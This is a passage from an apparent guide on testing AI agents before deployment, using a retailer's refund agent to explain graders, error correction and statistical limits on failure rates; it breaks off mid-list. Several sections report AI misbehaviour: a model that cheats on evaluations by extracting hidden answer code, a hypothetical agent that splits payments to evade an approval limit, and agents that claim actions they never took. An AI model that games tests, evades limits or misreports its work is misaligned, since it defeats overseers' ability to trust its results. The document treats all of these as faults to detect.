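Public benchmarks use some of the same rules. In τ²-bench, a run that exhausts its step limit scores zero, and τ-bench's retail policy allows a transfer to a person only when the request is outside what the agent can do.

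Handovers need a rule because they can change the score greatly. Suppose 20 of the 200 refunds need a member of staff. A model that handed over all 200 would score 100% if every handover counted as clean, but 10% under the rule in the table. Unnecessary handovers are still much safer than wrong payments, so the retailer should report the two separately. It might accept a candidate that hands over too often but reject one that pays too readily.

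The label "invalid" is the easiest to abuse. Whoever applies it should not know which model produced the run, and should check successful runs for faults as well as failed ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that the simulated customer in τ-bench sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried out the action. Some of these runs still counted as successes by accident.

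A task that every run fails also needs checking. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. It recommends preparing a reference solution for each task and confirming that the solution passes all the graders.

### How discarded runs change a result

Leaving out questionable runs distorts a result just as leaving out diverged runs does, and the effect can be very large. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that used its measure of a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run without stopping.

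The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
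|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

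The retailer could see a milder version of this. Suppose the candidate handles 180 of 200 refunds cleanly and fails 8. In the other 12, it pays the right amount but splits the payment to stay under the approval limit. The clean rate is 90% if those 12 count as failures, 95.7% if the retailer discards them and 96% if they count as successes. Discarding them therefore raises the rate almost as much as counting them as successes. They are also disqualifying events on the retailer's list, so the candidate would lose the refund work whatever its score.

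The instructions are sometimes partly to blame for such a run. METR notes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If the retailer finds that its instructions omitted the approval limit, it should correct them and repeat those tasks with both models. The original runs stay in the report, with the reason for the repeat.

### What each kind of grader can detect

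The retailer has four kinds of grader to choose from, and each detects a different range of faults.

| Grader | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State check: a program compares the database with the correct result | Wrong amounts, missing changes, unwanted changes | Skipped checks, false statements to the customer |
| Step assertion: a program tests a rule on the trace | Missing, forbidden or badly ordered steps | Errors of meaning, and good solutions that nobody expected |
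| Model grader: a language model applies the rubric | False claims, misread requests, unanswered questions | Subtle errors, with different verdicts possible on the same run |
| Human review | Everything above, plus faults that the rubric doesn't mention | Whatever a tired or hurried reader overlooks |

State checks should come first because they take little effort to run and don't depend on anyone's opinion. For each task, τ²-bench carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's copy. The comparison catches missing or extra changes, regardless of how the agent looked things up. State checks also catch failures in runs that looked smooth. The best of the 18 models that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of single attempts, and many of the failed attempts across the models had made valid changes and ended without any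 error.

Cao and colleagues measured how much a check of the outcome misses. They ran three models on τ-bench and then had GPT-5 review each conversation against six further conditions. These covered whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. The retail results were:

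| Model | Success by τ-bench's rules | Success with the six conditions added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes, depending on the model and the task area, had broken at least one condition. Mistral fell from second place to last. These are older models, and the conditions are strict, since an unanswered question fails a run just as a forbidden refund does. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successes that GPT-5 had flagged in the airline tasks and agreed with 93.8% to 95.2% of the verdicts, depending on the model. They checked only flagged runs, so their reading doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

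A program can find some of these violations without a model's help. Kohl and colleagues write assertions about individual steps in the trace, for example that the agent called a particular tool. A failed assertion shows which step went wrong, whereas a test of the final answer shows only that something did. But assertions can be too rigid. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test in τ²-bench, as written, after finding a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result. The retailer should assert only what its policy requires, such as an identity check before any payment, and allow the lookups in any order.

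A model grader can then compare the agent's messages with the trace, which is difficult to do with fixed rules. For example, "Your refund is on its way" is true only if the payment tool accepted the request. The grader should receive the policy, the trace and the result of the state check, and should judge one condition at a time. For the refunds themselves, people can read every run. At six minutes each, 400 runs from the two models would take 40 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a decision about unattended payments.

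### Making human review trustworthy

Reviewers who know which runs came from the new model may judge them more generously or more harshly, so the retailer should remove model names, shuffle the runs and hide the automatic verdicts. Reviewers may still recognize the model by its writing style. The retailer can check by asking them to guess which model produced each run. If they're right far more than half the time, the grading wasn't blind.

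Two people should grade some of the same runs separately. In Verint's migration study, the three assessors judged answers without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts, and they still disagreed. They first tried to forgive an incomplete list unless the missing item would cause the customer a problem, but this left too many ambiguous cases. They settled on a simpler rule and marked an answer wrong if it left out any item from a requested list. Some disagreements were mistakes, as when an assessor misread a passage about a limit on welfare benefits and accepted an answer that contradicted it.

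The share of runs on which reviewers agree can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each reject 5% of runs completely at random. They will still agree on 90.5% of them:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers actually agree on 96% of runs, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is much weaker agreement than 96% suggests. The retailer should look at the disputed runs, clarify the rubric and grade again.

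For order queries and account changes, where a program or model does most of the grading, reviewers should read a random sample of the runs that passed as well as the failures. Suppose the automatic grader passes 196 of 200 order queries, and reviewers find that 2 of 50 randomly chosen passes gave the customer a wrong delivery date. That suggests the grader missed about 8 failures among the 196, which would raise the failure rate from 2% to about 6%.

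Reading successful runs can also reveal that a score is measuring the wrong thing. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* gives an example from Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model appeared to do much better on a test that involved database queries. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the model tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared after he fixed the defect. Arize sells tools for testing AI systems and gives no scores, but the mistake is easy to make.

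### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Once people have graded a sample, the retailer can estimate how often the automatic grader is wrong and use that to correct its pass rate. The true-positive rate is the share of clean runs that the grader passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of unclean runs that it passes. Casey and colleagues estimated that the grader they chose had a true-positive rate of 0.905 and a false-positive rate of 0.375 on Verint's own questions.

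Suppose 180 of 200 runs are really clean. A grader with Verint's rates would pass about 163 of the 180, and about 7 or 8 of the 20 unclean ones. That makes roughly 170 passes, or 85%, although the true rate is 90%. In general,

observed pass rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed pass rate = false-positive rate + true rate × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

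and therefore

true rate = (observed pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders in the same way. With Verint's rates, observed pass rates of 90% and 85% become

(0.90 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375) = 0.99

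(0.85 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375) = 0.90

The difference between the two models grows from 5 points to about 9, because the grader passes many bad answers, which hides part of the difference. The formula can also give impossible results. An observed pass rate of 92% would give a true rate of 103%, which means at least one of the inputs is wrong.

Verint used its rates differently. Casey and colleagues turned each verdict into a probability, assuming at the start that any answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. On Verint's questions, the grader passed 81.9% of the answers from Qwen3-32B. Their method estimates that 60.8% were correct, while the formula above gives 84%. The assessors judged 54 answers by hand and found 40 correct, so starting from even odds seems pessimistic. Both methods rank models in the same order, but Verint's produces smaller gaps between the models.

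### Carrying the uncertainty through

Those 54 answers are too few for a reliable correction. Only 14 of them were wrong, and the grader passed 5 of the 14. The 90% intervals run from 0.822 to 0.966 for the true-positive rate and from 0.191 to 0.577 for the false-positive rate. If the true-positive rate were 0.966 and the false-positive rate stayed at 0.375, an observed 85% would be corrected to 80% instead of 90%.

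A margin of error that covers only the runs is therefore too narrow. For 200 runs with an observed pass rate of 85%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5 points if the retailer treats the grader's rates as exact. Including the uncertainty in Verint's rates raises the standard error to about 9 points, so a corrected estimate of 90% is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

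Simulation is the usual way to work this out. A program draws plausible values for the two rates and the pass rate, applies the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for an interval that includes uncertainty about the grader, and a method for choosing which examples to label to narrow the interval.

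*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an 11.3-point gap between two experimental conditions, measured by an automatic scorer, that fell to 3.2 points after the correction. The interval from 200,000 simulated draws ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the study didn't establish which condition scored higher. It had 48 labelled examples for each condition, about as many as Verint had for its own questions.

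### A grader that suits one model better

The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on both models. Casey and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable because their grader could consult reference material. They warn that a grader without that material would need more testing.

Different models fail in different ways. In the airline tasks, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 often said it would take an action but never called the tool, while Mistral-Large-3 miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. A grader tuned to catch invented details could easily miss an action that was promised but never taken.

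Suppose the current model and the new model each handle 90% of account changes cleanly, and the grader passes every clean run. The grader also passes 10% of the current model's bad runs, whose faults the grader's designers know well, and 60% of the new model's bad runs. The current model then scores 91% and the new model 96%, even though they are equally reliable. Correcting both scores using the grader's error rates on the current model still leaves the new model 5.6 percentage points ahead.

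Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
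| Correction with one set of rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval still excluded the true value. PPI++ starts from hand-graded examples of each model's own answers and uses the automatic grader only to adjust for differences between those examples and the remaining answers. It was the only method here that clearly identified the better model, although it overstated that model's lead.

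This grader was unusually poor. The difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, which the formula divides by, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.53 for Verint's grader. A refund grader with access to the database should do far better. But in mathematics, where the grader's quality didn't clearly differ between the two models, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's quality for each model, and making a weaker claim if that quality is low or differs between them.

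The retailer should therefore hand-grade runs from both models. A plain random sample is inefficient for this, because 100 order queries with a 98% clean rate contain only about two bad ones, too few to measure a false-positive rate. Verint had to drop one of its test sets for this reason. The retailer can avoid estimating the two rates by having people read every run that the grader failed and a random sample of those it passed, then weighting the results as it does with strata. In the order-query example, reviewers found 48 of 50 sampled passes clean. If they also find that one of the four failed runs was clean after all, the estimate is

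(196 × 48/50 + 1) / 200 = 94.6%

The grader had reported 98%. The retailer repeats the calculation with the other model's runs, so neither model's result depends on how the grader scores the other's runs.

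## How many runs support which claim

If the candidate handles all 200 locked refunds without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails on 1% of refunds has a 13% chance of getting through 200 without a failure. The retailer therefore needs to know how high the true rate could be, given the number of refunds the candidate has handled without a failure.

### What a clean record rules out

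If a model fails on a share p of refunds and the runs are independent, each run has a 1 − p chance of being clean. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

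| Clean runs, no failures | Upper limit | 3/n | Failures a day the record can't rule out, in 100 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 63 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 26 |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 5 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that holds an agent's actions for human approval, and criticises the common practice of lifting the gate after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time, because the upper limit on the failure rate is still 26%. That limit is not the chance that the next action fails. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of a failure on the eleventh action would be 1 in 12, or about 8%.

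Some people adopt a new model on much less evidence. In *The Next Model Shipped Before My Last One Finished Probation*, Zander describes how he changes models on his ten scheduled agents. The candidate first handles 15 recorded cases: eight normal ones, four edge cases and three in which a tool fails. It then does three scheduled runs alongside the old model, with its outgoing messages held as drafts. After three clean runs, he switches the old model off.

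After three clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Adding the 15 recorded cases would lower that limit to 15% if they were random draws, but he chose them by hand. Three runs can still catch frequent faults. If a fault affects a share p of all runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in three runs is 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 88% for a fault that affects half of all runs, 27% for one in ten and 3% for one in a hundred. A missing permission or a date format that the new model always gets wrong will almost certainly show up, and nobody outside will see the result because the messages are only drafts. For the retailer, three clean refunds would be a sensible check that the new model is connected properly before the real test begins.

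Clean runs under human supervision are also weaker evidence than they look. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that its gate counts only the actions a person approved. If reviewers reject the bad actions, the record partly measures the reviewers, who won't be there when the agent works alone. The retailer avoids this problem by counting any refund that staff had to correct as a failure.

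### After one or two failures

A failure doesn't end the calculation. With one failure in n runs, the upper limit is the rate at which zero or one failure would come up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

| Failures | Runs needed for a limit of 1% | Limit after 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1.49% |
| 1 | 473 | 2.35% |
| 2 | 628 | 3.11% |

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to decide whether a company should accept an outside supplier's agent without seeing its code. To show with 90% confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most 5%, it requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

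Starting the count again after every failure takes far more runs. An agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 approvals on average to get 59 clean ones in a row, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. Restarting also discards useful evidence, such as 58 clean runs before a failure. The retailer should keep every run and recalculate the limit. It should start a new count only when it changes the configuration, for example by adding a cap to the payment tool.

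All this applies to ordinary failures, since a single disqualifying event still blocks promotion.

### Where the tolerance comes from

The calculations so far don't say whether the retailer should aim for 1% or 0.1%. That depends on what it gains from the candidate and what a failure costs. Suppose the candidate saves $0.50 per refund and a wrong refund costs $400, including the staff time spent on sorting it out. (The $50 per failure in the earlier example was an average that included slow replies and refunds wrongly declined.) The saving disappears if wrong refunds increase by

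0.50 / 400 = 0.125%

That is one extra wrong refund in 800. At 100 refunds a day, the retailer saves $50 a day, but it loses all of those savings if the candidate makes one more mistake than the incumbent every eight days.

The 0.125% is the break-even increase over the incumbent's rate of wrong refunds. One demanding way to show that the candidate stays within it is to test whether its total rate is below 0.125%, which takes 2,396 runs without a wrong refund. Alternatively, the retailer could have staff approve every refund above $50. If that lowers the cost of a wrong refund to about $50, the break-even increase rises to 1%, and 299 runs without a wrong refund are enough.

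Break-even is the most the retailer should tolerate, because at that point it takes on extra mistakes for no profit. A company with more to lose can reasonably choose a much lower figure. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* leaves the tolerance to the operator, but treats no number of clean runs as enough for 13 kinds of action, including deleting data and reading credentials, since a good record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible.

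### Small rates over many steps

A failure rate that looks negligible for one step may be serious for a long task. On the assumptions used for the four-step kettle refund, if an agent takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, the share of tasks that succeed is

0.995^20 = 90%

For 99% of 20-step tasks to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or fail once in 2,000. Showing this by testing single steps takes about 6,000 steps with no failures. Testing 299 whole tasks takes about the same amount of work, because they contain 5,980 steps, and it also covers errors that pass from one step to the next.

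*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines this problem in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and record whether it gets any further. If it always fails, they have seen only single attempts from those prepared states, whereas in deployment the agent might make many attempts. How much they can infer about deployment depends partly on whether the agent starts over after a failure or keeps its progress. The retailer wants its agent to succeed, but it has the same reason to test tasks from start to finish.

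Failures also add up over time. An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions, and fails five times on average. The retailer handles 1,000 refunds in ten days. If it can accept only one wrong refund a month, it should set its tolerance at one in 3,000, or 0.033%.

The retailer could reduce the rate by having a second agent check each refund, but the size of the reduction depends on how often both agents miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates. If each agent missed 2% of the errors independently, both would miss 0.04% of them. If the checker misses half of the errors that the first agent misses, the combined rate is 1%, which is 25 times as high.

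### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more runs than showing that one model's rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that 299 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another (0.5% against 1%), you need about 3,700 runs of each model on separate tasks.

Running both models on the same tasks reduces the number. Suppose the retailer runs them on 1,000 account changes:

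| | Candidate clean | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent clean** | 890 | 30 |
| **Incumbent fails** | 45 | 35 |

The candidate fixes 45 tasks that the incumbent got wrong and breaks 30 that it got right. Its clean rate is 93.5%, compared with 92.0% for the incumbent. The gain depends only on the 75 tasks where the models disagree:

gain = (45 − 30) / 1,000 = 1.5 points

standard error = √[45 + 30 − (45 − 30)²/1,000] / 1,000 = 0.86 points

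95% interval = 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.86 = −0.2 to +3.2 points

If the retailer treated the two results as coming from separate samples, the interval would run from −0.8 to +3.8. Comparing the models on the same tasks is more precise because a hard task is hard for both models, so its difficulty cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models and found that the unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test in the median case.

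The usual paired test is McNemar's (1947). If the models were equally good, each of the 75 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 30 would then happen about 10% of the time, which is too often to conclude that the candidate is better. A much smaller test can give a clearer result if the split is lopsided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, eight fixes and one break. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

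It may be enough for the retailer to show that the candidate isn't worse by more than some margin, especially if the candidate is cheaper. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. With a margin of one point, or five extra failed account changes a day, the candidate passes because the whole interval is above −1, but the test doesn't show that it is better.

The retailer has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it can always find one that the candidate meets. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed versions of coding models using a margin of 3 points, and states that the researchers chose it after seeing the data. The choice matters because some of the results were close. Of the three model sizes for which the paper lists adjusted values, two had results that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold after the researchers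 allowed for testing several sizes.

For refunds, a margin based on money may be too small to test. Suppose that the models disagree on 2% of refunds and are in fact equally good. To show that the candidate isn't worse by more than 0.125 points, the retailer would need about

0.02 × (1.645 / 0.00125)² = 35,000 refunds

That is almost a year's work. The 1.645 gives 95% confidence in one direction, since only a decline matters here. If refunds above $50 require approval, the margin rises to one point. That is eight times as wide, so the test needs only 1/64 as many refunds, or about 540.

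### Reading the broken tasks

Even if the candidate were clearly better overall, the retailer wouldn't know why it broke 30 tasks. Some of those failures may be due to chance. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same 25,282 questions several times, changing nothing or only things that in theory make no difference, such as the hardware. Tiny rounding differences still changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

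Agents vary more, since a small early difference can change every later step. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated 32 scenarios five times with one mid-range model. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on software repair tasks and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. They warn that reported gains of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

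The retailer should therefore run both models again on the 30 broken tasks, perhaps five times each, and read the traces. Suppose the candidate breaks 18 of them only occasionally and 12 every time, and all 12 are address changes for customers with two accounts. The retailer can send those requests to staff or correct the instructions. It should use the reruns only for diagnosis. Replacing the original results with them could raise the candidate's score but not lower it, because the reruns cover only tasks it failed.

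### Why repeats aren't new tasks

Suppose the retailer has only 100 refunds ready to run, so it runs each one ten times. These 1,000 runs provide much less information than running 1,000 different refunds would. If the candidate handles a gift-card refund correctly once, it will probably succeed the next nine times too, and none of those runs shows how it handles a refund in a foreign currency.

The within-task correlation measures how alike the repeats are. At 0, knowing the result of one run reveals nothing extra about the next run of the same task, and at 1 the results are always the same. With m runs of each task and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent runs is

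effective runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

For 100 tasks run ten times with a correlation of 0.5, that is

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective runs at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |

More repeats would add little, because with 100 tasks and this correlation the effective number of runs can't exceed 200. If all 1,000 runs had no failures, the 182 effective runs would support an upper limit of about 1.6% on the failure rate, not the 0.3% the retailer might claim by treating every run as independent. The 1.6% is approximate because, as Kaur notes, the formula corrects the variance of an average and doesn't strictly apply to a record without failures. The formula also covers different tasks with a common cause, such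 as the recalled-kettle refunds.

Published results can be unclear about what they count. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would have received one.

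Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistently a model handles a task. According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), more tasks improve the estimate of how much tasks differ, while more repeats improve the estimate of how much an agent varies on the same task. Repeats also make a comparison on a fixed set of tasks more precise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of 500 software repair tasks in which detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs of each task, and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36. To estimate the failure rate on future refunds, though, the retailer should use new refunds as long as it has any.

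### Looking at the results early

People rarely wait for a test to finish before they look at the results. Suppose the retailer plans 299 refunds and will accept the candidate if none fails. One does, so the team extends the test to 473, where the table allows one failure. After another failure, it extends the test to 628. Each step looks correct on its own, but a model that really fails on 1% of refunds now has three chances to pass. The probability that it passes at one of them is

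5.0% + 2.6% + 1.8% = 9.3%

That is nearly double the 5% the retailer thought it was accepting. If it wants three chances, it can decide in advance to divide the 5% among them. The first check then needs 408 clean runs instead of 299, and the later checks need more runs too.

The retailer can also use a limit that stays valid however often it checks the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives one from a betting game. In a simplified version for refunds, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the candidate's failure rate is below 1%. Each clean run multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01. If the true rate is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. If the money reaches $20, the retailer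 can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, even if it has checked after every run.

Without a failure this takes 302 runs, three more than the fixed plan. With one failure it takes 765 runs in total, compared with 473 in the fixed plan, because the gambler loses 99% of the money when the run fails. With bets half the size, the gambler loses only about half the money on a failure, but needs 601 runs to reach $20 without one. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes, so nobody has to guess the best size beforehand.

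For the first decision about refunds, a fixed number of runs is easier to explain and check. The betting method is better suited to live work, where people look at the numbers every day.

### Testing many strata

Dividing the work into strata creates a similar problem. If the retailer tests 12 strata at the 5% level and the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

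1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

The same thing can happen in the more dangerous direction. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that an operator who applies a 95% limit separately to 100 kinds of action should expect to wrongly approve about five in the worst case, where all 100 are just bad enough to deserve rejection.

The retailer can follow up every stratum that looks worse, because a false alarm takes only an afternoon of reading traces. A false approval costs money, so the retailer should divide the 5% among the strata for which it wants to claim a limit. With 12 strata, each then needs 546 clean runs instead of 299 for a limit of 1%, which is another reason to keep the number of strata small.

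Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to test whether a model has become worse across several groups of tasks. One pools all the disagreements, which works best if performance has slipped a little in every group. Another looks only at the group with the clearest decline, which works best if a single group is affected. The third, Fisher's method, combines the groups' separate results and is a compromise between the two. For a retailer worried about refunds, pooling is the least useful, because most of the pooled disagreements would come from order queries.

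### Using other people's evidence

By the time the retailer tests the candidate, the provider has published results and other companies may have used the model for weeks. The retailer can include this evidence by using Bayesian statistics. It starts with odds that reflect what it already believes, then multiplies them by the strength of its test results.

Kaur uses this method to decide how much evidence a test has to supply. Suppose the retailer's candidate fails on either 1% of refunds, which is unacceptable, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. The retailer thinks deploying an unacceptable model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. If both rates seem equally likely at the start, the test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean runs. If outside evidence already makes the acceptable rate ten times as likely as the unacceptable one, the test only has to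 shift the odds by a factor of ten, which takes 458 clean runs.

A single failure doesn't necessarily undo a good record. If 520 runs produce no failures, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. With one failure, they still shift by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times.

Small companies have the strongest case for using outside evidence. A shop with five refunds a day would need two months to collect 299 of them, and it seems wasteful to ignore what thousands of other users have learned. Even a large company uses outside evidence informally when it picks which models to test.

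The argument against relying on other users' results is that those users have different tools, instructions and customers. Kaur shows that a clean record on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Providers also choose what to publish, and a company that had a bad experience may not report it.

The result can depend heavily on how much weight the retailer gives outside evidence, and the data can't determine the right weight. Suppose another retailer reports two failures in 1,000 refunds, and the candidate has handled 200 of the retailer's own refunds without a failure. If the retailer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, its own refunds give an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. Counting the other retailer's refunds in full lowers the limit to 0.5%, while counting each as a tenth of a refund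 gives 1.1%.

For order queries, the retailer can reasonably give outside evidence some weight, because a mistake does little harm and will soon come to light. For refunds, it should report the limit from its own runs separately and require it to meet the tolerance. The retailer should need less evidence to act on bad news. If another company reports that the candidate paid customers twice, the retailer should test for that before going any further, even if it can't tell how often it happened.

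### What testing cannot show

For very rare failures, the number of runs becomes impossible. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion refunds, the retailer would need

3 / 0.000000001 = 3 billion refunds without a failure

At 100 a day, that would take about 82,000 years.

Engineers met this limit long before AI agents existed. In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could test flight-control software for long enough to demonstrate the failure rates aviation demands, around one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that a system that has run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. For the retailer, 200 clean refunds give about a 50% chance that the next 200 are all clean, assuming that every failure rate was equally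 likely at the start. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States.

Testing can also miss some kinds of failure entirely. Li and colleagues designed their method to put a limit on the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure the testers haven't seen. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. Refunds can probably go wrong in fewer ways than software can, so the retailer might need fewer runs, but 200 won't reveal every kind of failure.

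Even with a low limit on the failure rate, the average cost can be high if a single failure is expensive enough. Suppose a fault that occurs once in a million refunds makes the agent refund every order in the database, which costs $10 million. The fault then costs an average of $10 per refund, 20 times what the candidate saves, yet the retailer would need three million clean runs to rule it out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can limit the expected harm when the possible harm is unbounded.

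The retailer can set that limit in the harness, whose rules are ordinary code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) shows how to combine mathematical proof with sampling in programs of this kind. In one example, a safety monitor can give a wrong answer only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in 0.6% of cases. The software proves that the rest of the program is correct and samples only from that 0.6%, where each test is 176 times as informative. When a program's failures were concentrated like this, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than sampling alone.

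It doesn't work on a language model, which has no comparable set of rules to reason about. But a payment tool that rejects any refund above the price of the order, and stops after refunding $5,000 in a day, is simple enough to check line by line. The retailer then doesn't need three million runs to know that the agent can't refund the whole database, and can use its test to look for mistakes that are still possible within those limits.

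## How well replayed work predicts live behaviour

All the retailer's results come from recorded tasks, but its decision will affect future refunds. If the candidate fails on 3% of refunds in the test copy, its live failure rate could still be 1% or 6%. To learn how far to trust such a test, the retailer has to write down a forecast before the switch and check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for several of the models behind ChatGPT, with far more data than most companies have.

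### How OpenAI made its forecasts

The method has five steps:

1. Cut off recent conversations with the current model at randomly chosen user messages.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
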